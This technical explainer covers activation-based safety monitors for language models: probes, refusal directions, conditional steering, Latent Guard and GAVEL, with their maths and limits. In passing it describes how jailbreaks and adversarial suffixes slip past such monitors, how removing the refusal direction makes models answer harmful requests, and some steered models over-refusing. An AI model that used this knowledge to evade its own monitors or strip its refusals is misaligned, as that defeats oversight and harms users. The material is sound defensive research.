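# Activation-based monitors that switch a language model to refusal or non-disclosure

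## What an activation-based trigger is

An activation-based trigger is a safeguard that monitors a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The trigger uses some of these numbers to calculate a score for a property such as harmfulness. If the score is high enough, the trigger can make the model refuse, stop mid-reply or withhold a secret, or it can have the system send the user's request and the reply so far to a stronger check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put detectors of this kind into user-facing versions of its Gemini model, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic has tried on production traffic.

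*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) traces one harmful request through Beam, a guarded model from the AI company Reflection AI. The company trained a small classifier on Beam's activations to recognise cyberattacks and assistance with them. The classifier computes a new score after each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Over 19 consecutive tokens, the score climbs from near zero and passes the alert threshold. The system can then steer Beam toward a safe reply. If Beam refuses on its own, the score should drop again so that the refusal reaches the user. If Beam later starts to help, the score should rise early enough for the system to step in.

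An activation-based trigger has three parts: a score computed from the model's activations, a rule that compares the score with a threshold, and an action that follows when the score is too high. A developer can change any one part without changing the others. A minimal example is a demonstration program by Khatri (2026) in *Undercurrent*, a software library for running such detectors on live models. The program measures the length of one activation vector in GPT-2, a small early language model, and aborts the request if the length exceeds 500. It has all three parts of a trigger, but it would detect nothing of interest because the length of an activation vector carries very little information about the content of a request.

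### Tokens, layers and activations

For each token, a language model looks up a starting vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) does further work on the token's own vector. If x is the token's vector on entering a layer, the layer computes

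m = x + Attention(x and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

x_next = m + MLP(m)

and hands x_next to the layer above. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Each layer of the model adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. An activation is the value of that total for one token at one layer. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) lists the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as having 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A request of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. Many triggers use only a small part of these, such as the activation for a single token at a single layer.

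The choice of token at which a monitor reads activations matters a good deal. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no activation can reflect the whole request until the model reaches the request's last token. A chat model then processes a few fixed template tokens that close the user's turn and open the reply, and it produces its first word after the last of these. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) read activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template.

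### Dot product and cosine

The simplest useful score compares an activation with a reference vector, a stored direction in the same space that represents a concept such as harmfulness. Two common measures are the dot product and the cosine. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. The cosine divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction).

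Suppose activations had three entries instead of thousands, and the reference vector were (1, 2, 2), whose length is 3. Two prompts produce these activations:

| | Activation | Length | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 0 + 6 + 8 = 14 | 14 / (5 × 3) = 0.93 |
| Prompt B | (9, 6, 2) | 11 | 9 + 12 + 4 = 25 | 25 / (11 × 3) = 0.76 |

B looks more harmful by dot product, but A looks more harmful by cosine. A trigger that fires at a dot product of 20 would stop only B, and one that fires at a cosine of 0.85 would stop only A. The two measures disagree only because B is the longer vector. Halving every entry of B would lower its dot product to 12.5, below A's, without changing its cosine.

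In real models, activation lengths vary. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) notes that in the standard design they grow with depth, since each layer adds its output to what came before. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that length varies much more from prompt to prompt in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen models. Length mostly doesn't affect the model's computation, because most modern designs rescale the vector before each block processes it. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, swapped the directions or lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens and found that swapping directions disturbed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths.

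Concepts also seem to be represented mainly by an activation's direction rather than its length. Aparin and Gaintseva trained classifiers on seven models to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers that saw only direction did about as well as those that saw the full activation, while classifiers that saw only length did little better than guessing. None of the four datasets consisted of harmful requests, so this is evidence about triggers only by analogy. Naihin and Stambler, however, found that length carried useful information about sentiment. Many working detectors use a dot product, which depends on both direction and length. For example, a linear probe, the simplest kind of trained classifier, computes w · x + b, where x is the activation and training sets the weights w and the constant b. At a layer and token position where lengths are nearly constant, the dot product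 and cosine similarity rank prompts almost identically.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Imagine a trigger that screens 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the trigger flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Even at 1%, false alarms outnumber correct flags in this example because harmless requests are much more common. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so recall is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate.

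AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

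A probe with a high AUROC can still make a weak trigger. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, reworded 647 harmful requests so that they implied their aim without stating it. A linear probe on the activations of Google's Gemma-4-31B distinguished these from ordinary harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.91. When its threshold was set to flag 1% of the harmless requests, it caught 43% of the harmful ones.

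### From reading to switching

The idea of using a simple classifier to read a network's internal activations is older than today's chatbots. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate classifier, called a probe, on each of many layers in image-recognition networks. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured, so the image categories became steadily easier to tell apart with depth. They compared probes to thermometers because probes measure the model without changing it.

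In 2023 researchers began to use the same vectors to intervene as well as to measure. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) built a "reading vector" for harmfulness in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, from 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions. Its dot product with the activation classified new instructions as harmful or benign with over 90% accuracy. That accuracy held when they added a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals) that worked about half the time, and a string of near-gibberish that worked in the vast majority of cases. The vector could therefore be used to detect harmful requests even when the model went on to answer them, as a trigger requires.

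Others focused on changing the model's behaviour, which is called steering. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added it to the activations on other text to shift the sentiment of the output. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of such pairs to reduce noise and added the resulting vector at every token after the prompt.

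In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied both techniques to refusal in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the average activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones. They did this at every layer and every template token after the instruction, and kept the difference, r, that best controlled refusal on a separate set of examples.

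They then tested r in both directions. To erase it, they removed from every activation x the component along r̂, which is r rescaled to length 1:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions now answered many of them. Adding the direction r at a single layer (x′ = x + r) instead made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga could be dangerous. Refusal in these models thus depended on r, and adding r was enough to cause it.

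Arditi and colleagues caution that their result may not carry over to larger or proprietary models. They also note that the meaning of the direction is unclear, since it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The 2024 finding is therefore more reliable as an account of how to control refusal than as a full account of what produces it.

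This ambiguity matters if the direction is used as a detector. Arditi and colleagues also appended an adversarial suffix, a machine-generated string of gibberish, to harmful instructions for a small Qwen model. The cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction dropped to roughly the level of harmless instructions. A trigger based on this direction would have missed the attack, whereas the harmfulness vector of Zou and colleagues kept working under a similar suffix. The comparison is loose because the models and suffixes differed, but it suggests that a model can represent harm without moving toward refusal.

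*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* sketches how that could happen. In its account, early and middle layers determine whether a request calls for refusal, middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers turn a strong signal there into an apology. In one test, Gemma-2-2b answered a request to develop a strategy for hugging a person, but strengthening an early-layer feature associated with sexual content made it refuse. The study covers only three hand-written prompts on one small model, so the three-stage account is tentative.

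Steering alone is a poor safeguard because adding a refusal vector to every input makes the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Lee and colleagues therefore use two vectors. One, the condition vector, serves only to determine whether to intervene. When the condition holds, the system adds the other, the behaviour vector, to produce a refusal.

### Alongside refusal training and text guards

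Developers already train models to refuse. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but gives the operator no separate score to inspect or threshold to adjust. An operator who finds the model too strict has to retrain it or reword its instructions, but could loosen a trigger by changing its threshold. The main reason for adding a trigger is that current training does not make refusal robust enough against attackers, as Kramár and colleagues point out.

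A text guard is a separate model that judges the wording of a request or reply; Meta's Llama Guard is a common example. It can protect any model, including one that the operator can only use through another company's interface. A trigger needs access to the activations, and its builder has to fit it to the model it will protect. Text guards have usually been more accurate than triggers. Alfano and colleagues concede this about earlier probes, but their own classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a text monitor built on the large language model Kimi K3, at a setting that flagged at most 5% of benign sessions in validation. Their classifier had an advantage because it was trained on more than a million labelled passages from sessions of this type.

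Probes and text classifiers can also work together, provided that they fail on different requests. *Activation Monitoring* reports that their errors are uncorrelated. But Karne later tested four text guards and three monitors that read activations, and found that 15 of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict.

Reading activations adds little computation because the protected model produces them anyway. The trigger adds only its own arithmetic, whereas a text guard as large as the protected model could double the total computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model monitor. The reading is also ready before the first word of the reply. Khatri argues that a probe, unlike a text guard, can flag a problem before any problematic text exists. This is true of text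 in the reply but less true of the request, which a text guard can read as soon as the user sends it.

A score taken at the last template token, just before the reply begins, may only repeat the model's decision to answer or refuse. The first word of the reply is computed from the activation at that token, so the decision must already be present in it. The score would then be high on requests the model was about to refuse and low on those it was about to answer. Mishra and colleagues found signs of this in 15 models. At the same false-alarm rate, readings at that token caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%, but the gain followed each model's own decision. Readings at the last token of the instruction were largely independent of the decision, and they caught fewer harmful prompts than the models' own refusals did.

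## Choosing what to detect and building the reference vector

A builder must first decide whether the monitor should detect a harmful request, a harmful reply, or signs that the model is about to comply. These don't always occur together, since a model may refuse a harmful request, refuse a harmless one, or give a harmful reply to a request that looked innocent. The choice determines which tokens the monitor reads and which examples the builder has to collect.

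### The request and the decision to refuse

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that information about harm and refusal appears at different tokens. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens after the instruction are missing, which suggested that the decision to refuse sometimes forms at those tokens, after the model has processed the whole instruction.

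To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues sorted plain instructions, with no jailbreaks, into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. The activations for refused harmful instructions formed one cluster and those for answered harmless instructions formed another. The researchers then checked which cluster the other two groups were closer to. At the last token of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model answered tended to lie near the refused harmful cluster. At the last template token, they lay near the answered harmless cluster, and harmless instructions that the model refused lay near the refused harmful cluster. The researchers also tried neighbouring positions, but the activations separated requests by harm only at the last token of the instruction.

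They then computed a direction from each position and added it to the activations for harmless instructions. Either direction made the model refuse. To tell the two apart, they appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm, because that direction makes refusal words more likely and "No" may be one of them.

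This division between the two positions matches what Mishra and colleagues found. A trigger meant to catch harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer should therefore read the last token of the instruction. The last template token is better for predicting whether the model will refuse, for example to find harmless requests it is about to reject.

A builder who wants to detect when the model intends to comply could combine the two readings and act when the harm score is high and the refusal score is low. The builder could also predict the outcome directly. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) describes a detector that uses the activations of "safety neurons" to predict, before the model writes anything, whether its reply will contain harmful content.

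### Harm in the reply

Some attacks hide the harm so well that it can't be detected from the prompt. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the reply instead. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply, then subtracted the average for benign replies from the average for harmful ones. To get harmful replies, they removed the refusal direction from the model so that it would answer harmful prompts. They built a refusal direction for replies in a similar way, using refusals and harmful answers to the same prompts.

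They then measured three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B. DAN prompts the model to adopt a persona without restrictions, PAIR rewords the request, and CodeAttack disguises it as a programming task.

| Attack | Harm signal in prompt | Refusal signal in prompt | Both signals in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

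A trigger that acted on high harm and low refusal in the prompt would catch only DAN. PAIR is a problem for any monitor that uses the refusal direction to predict refusal, since the signal was high and the model complied anyway. A monitor that read the reply would have a better chance against all three, though by then the model would have written some of the harmful text. These results also somewhat overstate how well a live monitor would work, because Chua and colleagues measured each type of attack at the reply token where its signal peaked, which an operator could not know in advance.

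### From examples to a vector

The basic procedure is much the same for any target property. The builder collects examples that have the property and examples that lack it, runs the model on both sets, and records the activations at the chosen token. The builder then computes a vector for each candidate layer and picks a layer, ideally using examples that were not used to compute the vectors.

The simplest vector is the difference of means. If μ₊ is the average activation for harmful examples and μ₋ the average for harmless ones, then

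v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

where the division only rescales v to length 1. Chua and colleagues used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for their prompt directions. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) used 450 of each to compute a refusal direction at the last token.

The first principal component is the direction along which the examples vary most. Having subtracted the overall mean μ from every activation xᵢ, the builder looks for the unit vector v that maximises

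Σ (v · (xᵢ − μ))²

This calculation doesn't use the labels, so the direction it finds may have nothing to do with harm. Suppose activations had two entries, the first indicating harm and the second indicating topic, with harmful examples at (2, 5) and (2, −5) and harmless ones at (0, 5) and (0, −5). The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the harm entry. But the variance along the topic entry is 25 times larger, so the first principal component is (0, 1), which can't separate harmful examples from harmless ones.

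The builder can fix this by pairing each harmful example with a harmless one on the same topic and subtracting the midpoint of each pair, which cancels the topic. The four examples become (1, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the first principal component becomes (1, 0). This works only if the two examples in each pair actually share a topic.

A linear probe uses the labels of individual examples. Give each harmful example the label y = 1 and each harmless one y = −1. A common form of training, logistic regression, then chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

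Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))) + λ|w|²

The first term penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary, and the second keeps the weights small. Unlike the difference of means, a probe can learn to discount entries that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ (a table of how the entries vary together), the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). These weights are proportional to the difference of means when every entry varies equally and independently.

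That flexibility requires a lot of data. For activations with 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, far more than a few hundred examples can determine. A probe may therefore fit chance patterns in its training set. Mishra and colleagues cite a finding by Tillman and Mossing (2025) that probes beat asking a language model for a verdict only when enough labels are available.

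| Method | Use of labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Divides examples into two groups | Includes every average difference between the groups |
| First principal component | Only to orient the vector and set the threshold | May follow variation unrelated to the target |
| Linear probe | Fits the boundary to every example | Can overfit small datasets |

The choice of layer matters as much as the method. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and least alike between layers 20 and 28. A vector from layer 12 would thus be a poor choice for telling the two concepts apart. They rank layers by the product of four numbers between 0 and 1:

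(1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the prompt) × (the same in the reply) × |cos(prompt harm, reply harm)| × |cos(prompt refusal, reply refusal)|

The product is high only in layers where harm and refusal are distinct and each keeps roughly the same direction from prompt to reply. Others choose layers by simpler rules. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* uses layers at 36%, 62.5% and 75% of the model's depth. Mishra and colleagues choose a layer for their linear probes by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four-fifths of the examples and testing on the rest.

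### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned their finding about the two positions into a detector called Latent Guard. It avoids having to choose a layer by averaging over all of them. For a request x, let hₗ(x) be the activation at layer l and the last token of the instruction, and let μₗ⁺ and μₗ⁻ be the average activations there for harmful and harmless examples. In a model with L layers, the score is

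score(x) = 1/(L + 1) × Σₗ [cos(hₗ(x), μₗ⁺) − cos(hₗ(x), μₗ⁻)]

with the sum running from l = 0, the token's starting vector, to l = L. Latent Guard flags the request if the score is zero or higher, which means that the activations are on average at least as close in angle to the harmful mean as to the harmless one.

Suppose that at one layer the harmful mean were (3, 4), the harmless mean (4, 3) and the new activation (1, 2). The activation's cosine similarities to the two means would be 0.98 and 0.89, a difference of 0.09. If the only other layer gave a difference of −0.03, the average would be 0.03 and Latent Guard would flag the request.

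At a single layer, the bracketed difference equals the dot product of the activation, rescaled to length 1, with a fixed vector: the harmful mean minus the harmless mean, each also rescaled to length 1. Latent Guard therefore closely resembles the difference of means, with a built-in threshold. The original recipe, as Mishra and colleagues reproduced it, needs only 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered.

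A drawback of averaging over every layer is that some layers contribute little. At layer 0 the vector depends only on the identity of the last token, so all requests that end in the same question mark token get the same contribution from that layer, whether they are harmful or harmless. Mishra and colleagues also built a variant that skips the first quarter of the layers and rescales each entry by its usual spread, so that a few large entries can't dominate the cosine.

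### The condition vector in CAST

Lee and colleagues call their method conditional activation steering, or CAST. To build a condition vector for harm, they started from SORRY-Bench, a collection of 45 categories of requests that a safe model should refuse. They had another language model, Mixtral 8x7B, write 90 harmful prompts per category, 4,050 in total. They paired each prompt with a randomly chosen instruction from Alpaca, a dataset of mostly ordinary tasks.

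They averaged the activations over all tokens for each prompt at each layer, subtracted a mean, and took the first principal component as the condition vector for that layer. They describe this mean as the average of all examples, but their formula, (H⁺ + H⁻)/2, could also mean the midpoint of each pair. Even then, subtracting the midpoints would not cancel the topic, because the prompts are paired at random and have no topic in common.

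A grid search then tries combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction. The last of these specifies whether the trigger should fire above the threshold or below it. The search keeps the combination with the highest F1 score on the training examples, where

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

F1 depends on how common harmful prompts are. A trigger with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.88 when half the prompts are harmful, as in this training set, but only 0.57 when 1 in 101 is. The combination with the highest F1 on balanced data may therefore be far from the best for real traffic.

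For Hermes 2 Pro, an open chat model built on Llama 3, the search chose layer 7 and a condition that fires below a threshold of 0.048. With that setting, the steered model refused 83.3% of harmful test prompts and 2.4% of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues list harm conditions for seven models. Four fire above the threshold and three below it, and the thresholds range from 0.031 for a small Qwen model to 0.558 for Zephyr. They say they searched only the first half of each model's layers, but the setting for Danube 3 is layer 15 of 24.

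The margin between prompts that should trigger refusal and prompts that shouldn't can be very small. In an online demonstration for *CAST*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues make Hermes 2 Pro refuse legal questions. The search selected layer 7 and a threshold of 0.038, with an F1 of 0.829. Four ordinary prompts score above the threshold, between 0.0394 and 0.0416, and four legal ones score below it, between 0.0296 and 0.0352. The trigger gets all eight right, but the closest legal and ordinary prompts differ by only 0.004. If the scores were plain cosines, that would be about a quarter of a degree between two angles of almost 88 degrees.

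Anyone who reuses the code should also check the comparison setting, which describes the threshold relative to the score. In the demonstration it is set to "larger", so the trigger fires when the threshold is larger than the score. The paper gives this condition as a score "smaller than 0.048".

### What happens to the sign

It may seem odd that a vector for harm should fire on low scores. Part of the explanation is that the score ignores which way the activation points along the condition vector. CAST doesn't take the cosine of the activation h with the condition vector c. It first projects h onto c, which gives the part of h that lies along c, and then takes the cosine of h with that projection. The projection is

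proj(h) = k c, where k = (c · h) / (c · c)

Its cosine with h is

cos(h, k c) = k (h · c) / (|h| |k| |c|) = (k / |k|) cos(h, c)

Since c · c is positive, k has the same sign as h · c, and therefore the same sign as cos(h, c). The factor k/|k| is 1 when the cosine is positive and −1 when it is negative. The result is always

cos(h, proj(h)) = |cos(h, c)|

except when h is exactly perpendicular to c, in which case the projection is zero and the cosine is undefined. With c = (1, 2, 2), for example, the activations (0, 3, 4) and (0, −3, −4) both score 0.93, although they point in opposite directions.

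Taking the absolute value of the cosine loses its sign, but it also gives the same score whether the software returns v or −v, which describe the same principal component. The sign isn't needed when harmful and harmless prompts lie on the same side of zero at different distances. If harmful prompts had cosines near 0.03 and harmless ones near 0.06, the rule "smaller than 0.048" would separate them. But if harmful prompts were near 0.05 and harmless ones near −0.05, both would score about 0.05 and no threshold could tell them apart. Either case could occur, because Lee and colleagues subtract the mean when they build c but don't subtract it from h when they compute the score.

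In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply tanh to each entry of the projection before taking the cosine, which they say makes the behaviour more predictable. Tanh leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged and squeezes large ones into the range from −1 to 1. It doesn't restore the sign. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing h also reverses the transformed projection and leaves the cosine between them unchanged.

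The tanh step limits the influence of very large entries and makes the score depend on the length of h as well as its direction. The effect should often be tiny. If a projection has 4,096 entries and length 1, a typical entry is about 0.016, which tanh changes by less than a hundredth of 1%. A builder who needs the sign can subtract μ from the activation and use the ordinary cosine with c, after checking on labelled examples whether a positive or negative cosine corresponds to harm.

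### Single neurons as detectors

The methods so far need examples of the target. Another method is to look for a part of the model that already responds to it. Each feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by a number that depends on the input. That number can serve as a score without training or labelled prompts.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons in open models as detectors of harmful text. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of those passages, and a readout of what each neuron contributes to the model's output. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity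 search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They seem most useful for a new type of harm that has no labelled data yet.

A monitor may raise false alarms if a neuron it relies on responds to several unrelated things. In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. False alarms are still possible, because a neuron can do the same job in very different contexts. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B helps produce the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A monitor for hacking that relied on this neuron would also respond to questions about the Bible.

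### Combining detectors into rules

A single vector for "harmful" has to cover very different kinds of risk. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. CAST can handle this variation by using several condition vectors, each with its own layer and threshold. A rule can then make the model refuse if a request matches, for example, hate speech or legal advice.

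Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, break the target into smaller parts they call "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, creating content, or telling someone to click on something. A rule for phishing fires if the model is creating content and telling the reader to click on something, grant access or provide personal information. None of these elements is suspicious by itself. They object to broad categories because detectors trained on them have poor precision. For example, a detector trained on a hate-speech dataset may also flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures.

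To build a detector for an element, the researchers write or generate hundreds of short sentences that express it. They then ask the model to revise each sentence while thinking about the element, and record activations as it writes. This worked better than recording activations while the model read the sentences. The recorded activations are the outputs of each attention block before they are added to the residual stream, concatenated across several neighbouring layers. A classifier trained on these activations gives each new token a separate probability for every element, so it can detect several elements in the same token.

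The classifier's average true-positive rate (recall) for detecting elements was 95.5% with attention outputs and 82.3% with feed-forward block outputs. This supports using attention outputs, but recall doesn't measure how often the classifier fires by mistake. The figures are also for individual elements, and a rule that requires several can have lower recall. If a rule requires two elements and the classifier misses each independently 4.5% of the time, it will find both in about 91% of cases.

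Although the training sentences isolate one element at a time, the classifier coped with combinations to a useful extent. Of the malicious conversations it detected, 54% contained tokens with several active elements. It may be harder to decide how close together the elements must occur. In most of the experiments, Rozenfeld and colleagues let a rule combine elements from anywhere in the conversation. A user who asked for a newsletter and much later asked how to change a setting could satisfy the phishing rule, since the model would have created content and then told the user to click on a button.

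GAVEL's main attraction is that an operator can write a new rule from existing elements without retraining anything. The rules and example sentences are plain text, so organisations can share them, as security teams already share rules for detecting malware. Each model still needs its own classifier. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (July 2026) described GAVEL as still a research project that its developers were about to present at the Black Hat security conference.

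### When the contrast set is wrong

A difference of means contains every average difference between the two sets of examples, whether or not the builder intended it. One example in the CAST data pairs a request for insults to use against a mother-in-law at Easter dinner with a request for three reasons why robots matter in manufacturing. These prompts differ in subject, tone and length as well as harm. A vector built from many such pairs could separate the training data very well by detecting family quarrels or long prompts rather than harm.

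Length can affect the vector even when content is the same. If a monitor averages over all tokens and the fixed template accounts for 10 of them, the template makes up half the average for a 10-token request but only a tenth for a 90-token one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that averaging could introduce length-related biases and suggest that the last token may be more informative for long examples.

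They took more care with their vectors for specific categories, having GPT-4o rewrite each of 1,300 Alpaca prompts in five ways that kept the first word, a similar sentence structure and roughly the same number of words. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became a request for three actions for a heist in one version and three aspects of copyright law in another. Matching the prompts this way kept length and grammar from identifying the category, but the subject still could. That is fine for a trigger that should block legal questions but not for one that should detect harm.

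For harm, the informative comparison is between harmful and harmless requests on the same subject. Mishra and colleagues cite Schwarz (2026), in which the AUROC of activation probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on such requests, not far above chance. They also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that probes reading the last token had learned trigger words and failed on unfamiliar data. A builder can check for these problems by testing the finished vector on examples that differ in only one respect.

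| What the vector may have captured | Examples that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Topic | Requests on the same subject with different aims, such as poisoning someone and treating a poisoning |
| Length or format | Harmful and harmless rewrites with the same structure and word count |
| Alarming words | Harmless requests that sound violent, such as how to kill a frozen program, and harmful ones in calm language |
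| Refusal | Harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses |

The last row applies to Latent Guard. The model refused every harmful request in its training examples and answered every harmless one, so the labels for harm and refusal are identical. Reading the last token of the instruction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it from the training data. Latent Guard handles alarming words better, since some of its harmless examples come from XSTest, a set of safe prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

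A vector meant to represent refusal has a similar problem, because it depends on which refusals the builder collects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* classified the replies models gave when steered along each of 11 refusal directions and found that the most common type of refusal changed with the direction.

Another simple test, which needs no new examples, is to train an ordinary text classifier on the same prompts and compare it with the vector on the matched examples. Mishra and colleagues used a classifier based on TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often it uses each word and gives more weight to rare words. It ranked harmful requests better than the original Latent Guard in every model they tested. Such a result suggests that the vector captures little about harm beyond the wording of the request. If so, the text classifier is the better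 choice.

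## Turning token-by-token readings into one score

A probe or reference vector scores one token at a time, but a trigger needs one decision about the whole text. For a short request, the builder can read a single fixed position, as Latent Guard does with the last token of the instruction. A reply has no such position until the model finishes it, and by then the user may have read it. The system therefore has to combine the scores so far and update the result after each new token.

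Scoring every token with a vector fitted at the last one works poorly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) takes vectors fitted at the last token and compares reading only that token with using the highest score from any token. Using the highest score did worse in all six comparisons, losing up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness. The study didn't test vectors fitted to all tokens, which might have done better.

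### Averages and maxima

The two simplest ways to combine scores are to average them and to take the highest. Both can fail on long texts. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens, of which 20 belong to a harmful request and score +5, while the rest score −1. The average is

(20 × 5 − 99,980 × 1) / 100,000 = −0.9988

which is almost exactly what a harmless prompt would get. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the same 20 would bring the average to +0.2. A trigger that fires above zero would catch the short prompt and miss the long one.

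The maximum finds those 20 tokens however long the prompt is, but it also gives every harmless stretch of text a chance to cause a false alarm. Suppose a monitor scores text in short windows and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent, the share of harmless texts with at least one false flag is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

for texts of 1,000 windows. For texts of 100,000 windows, it is over 99.99%.

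Errors in real text are correlated. Neighbouring windows share most of their tokens, so one misleading phrase can cause a run of false flags. If false flags always came in runs of ten, there would be a tenth as many separate mistakes, and only about 1% of the 1,000-window texts would raise a false alarm. Errors may also cluster in certain texts, such as a microbiology lecture. The false alarm rate for whole texts could be anywhere from 0.01%, if all the windows in a text are flagged together, to 10%, if no text has more than one false flag. The builder has to measure this rate on complete texts because it can't be calculated from the rate for single windows alone.

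De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, measured false alarms per response for probes that detect when a model gets stuck repeating itself. They compared the probes with a monitor that flags tokens at random, which could flag only about one token in 10,000 to keep false alarms to 5% of healthy responses. The probes also flagged a larger share of tokens the longer a healthy response ran, so the error rate per token can rise with length.

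### Five ways to combine the scores

Kramár and colleagues compare several rules that try to find a short harmful passage without reacting to every stray word. Let sₜ be the score of token t in a text of n tokens. The mean is

S = (1/n) Σ sₜ

An exponential moving average gives more weight to recent tokens. It starts at E₀ = 0, and the final score is its highest value:

Eₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) Eₜ₋₁

S = maxₜ Eₜ

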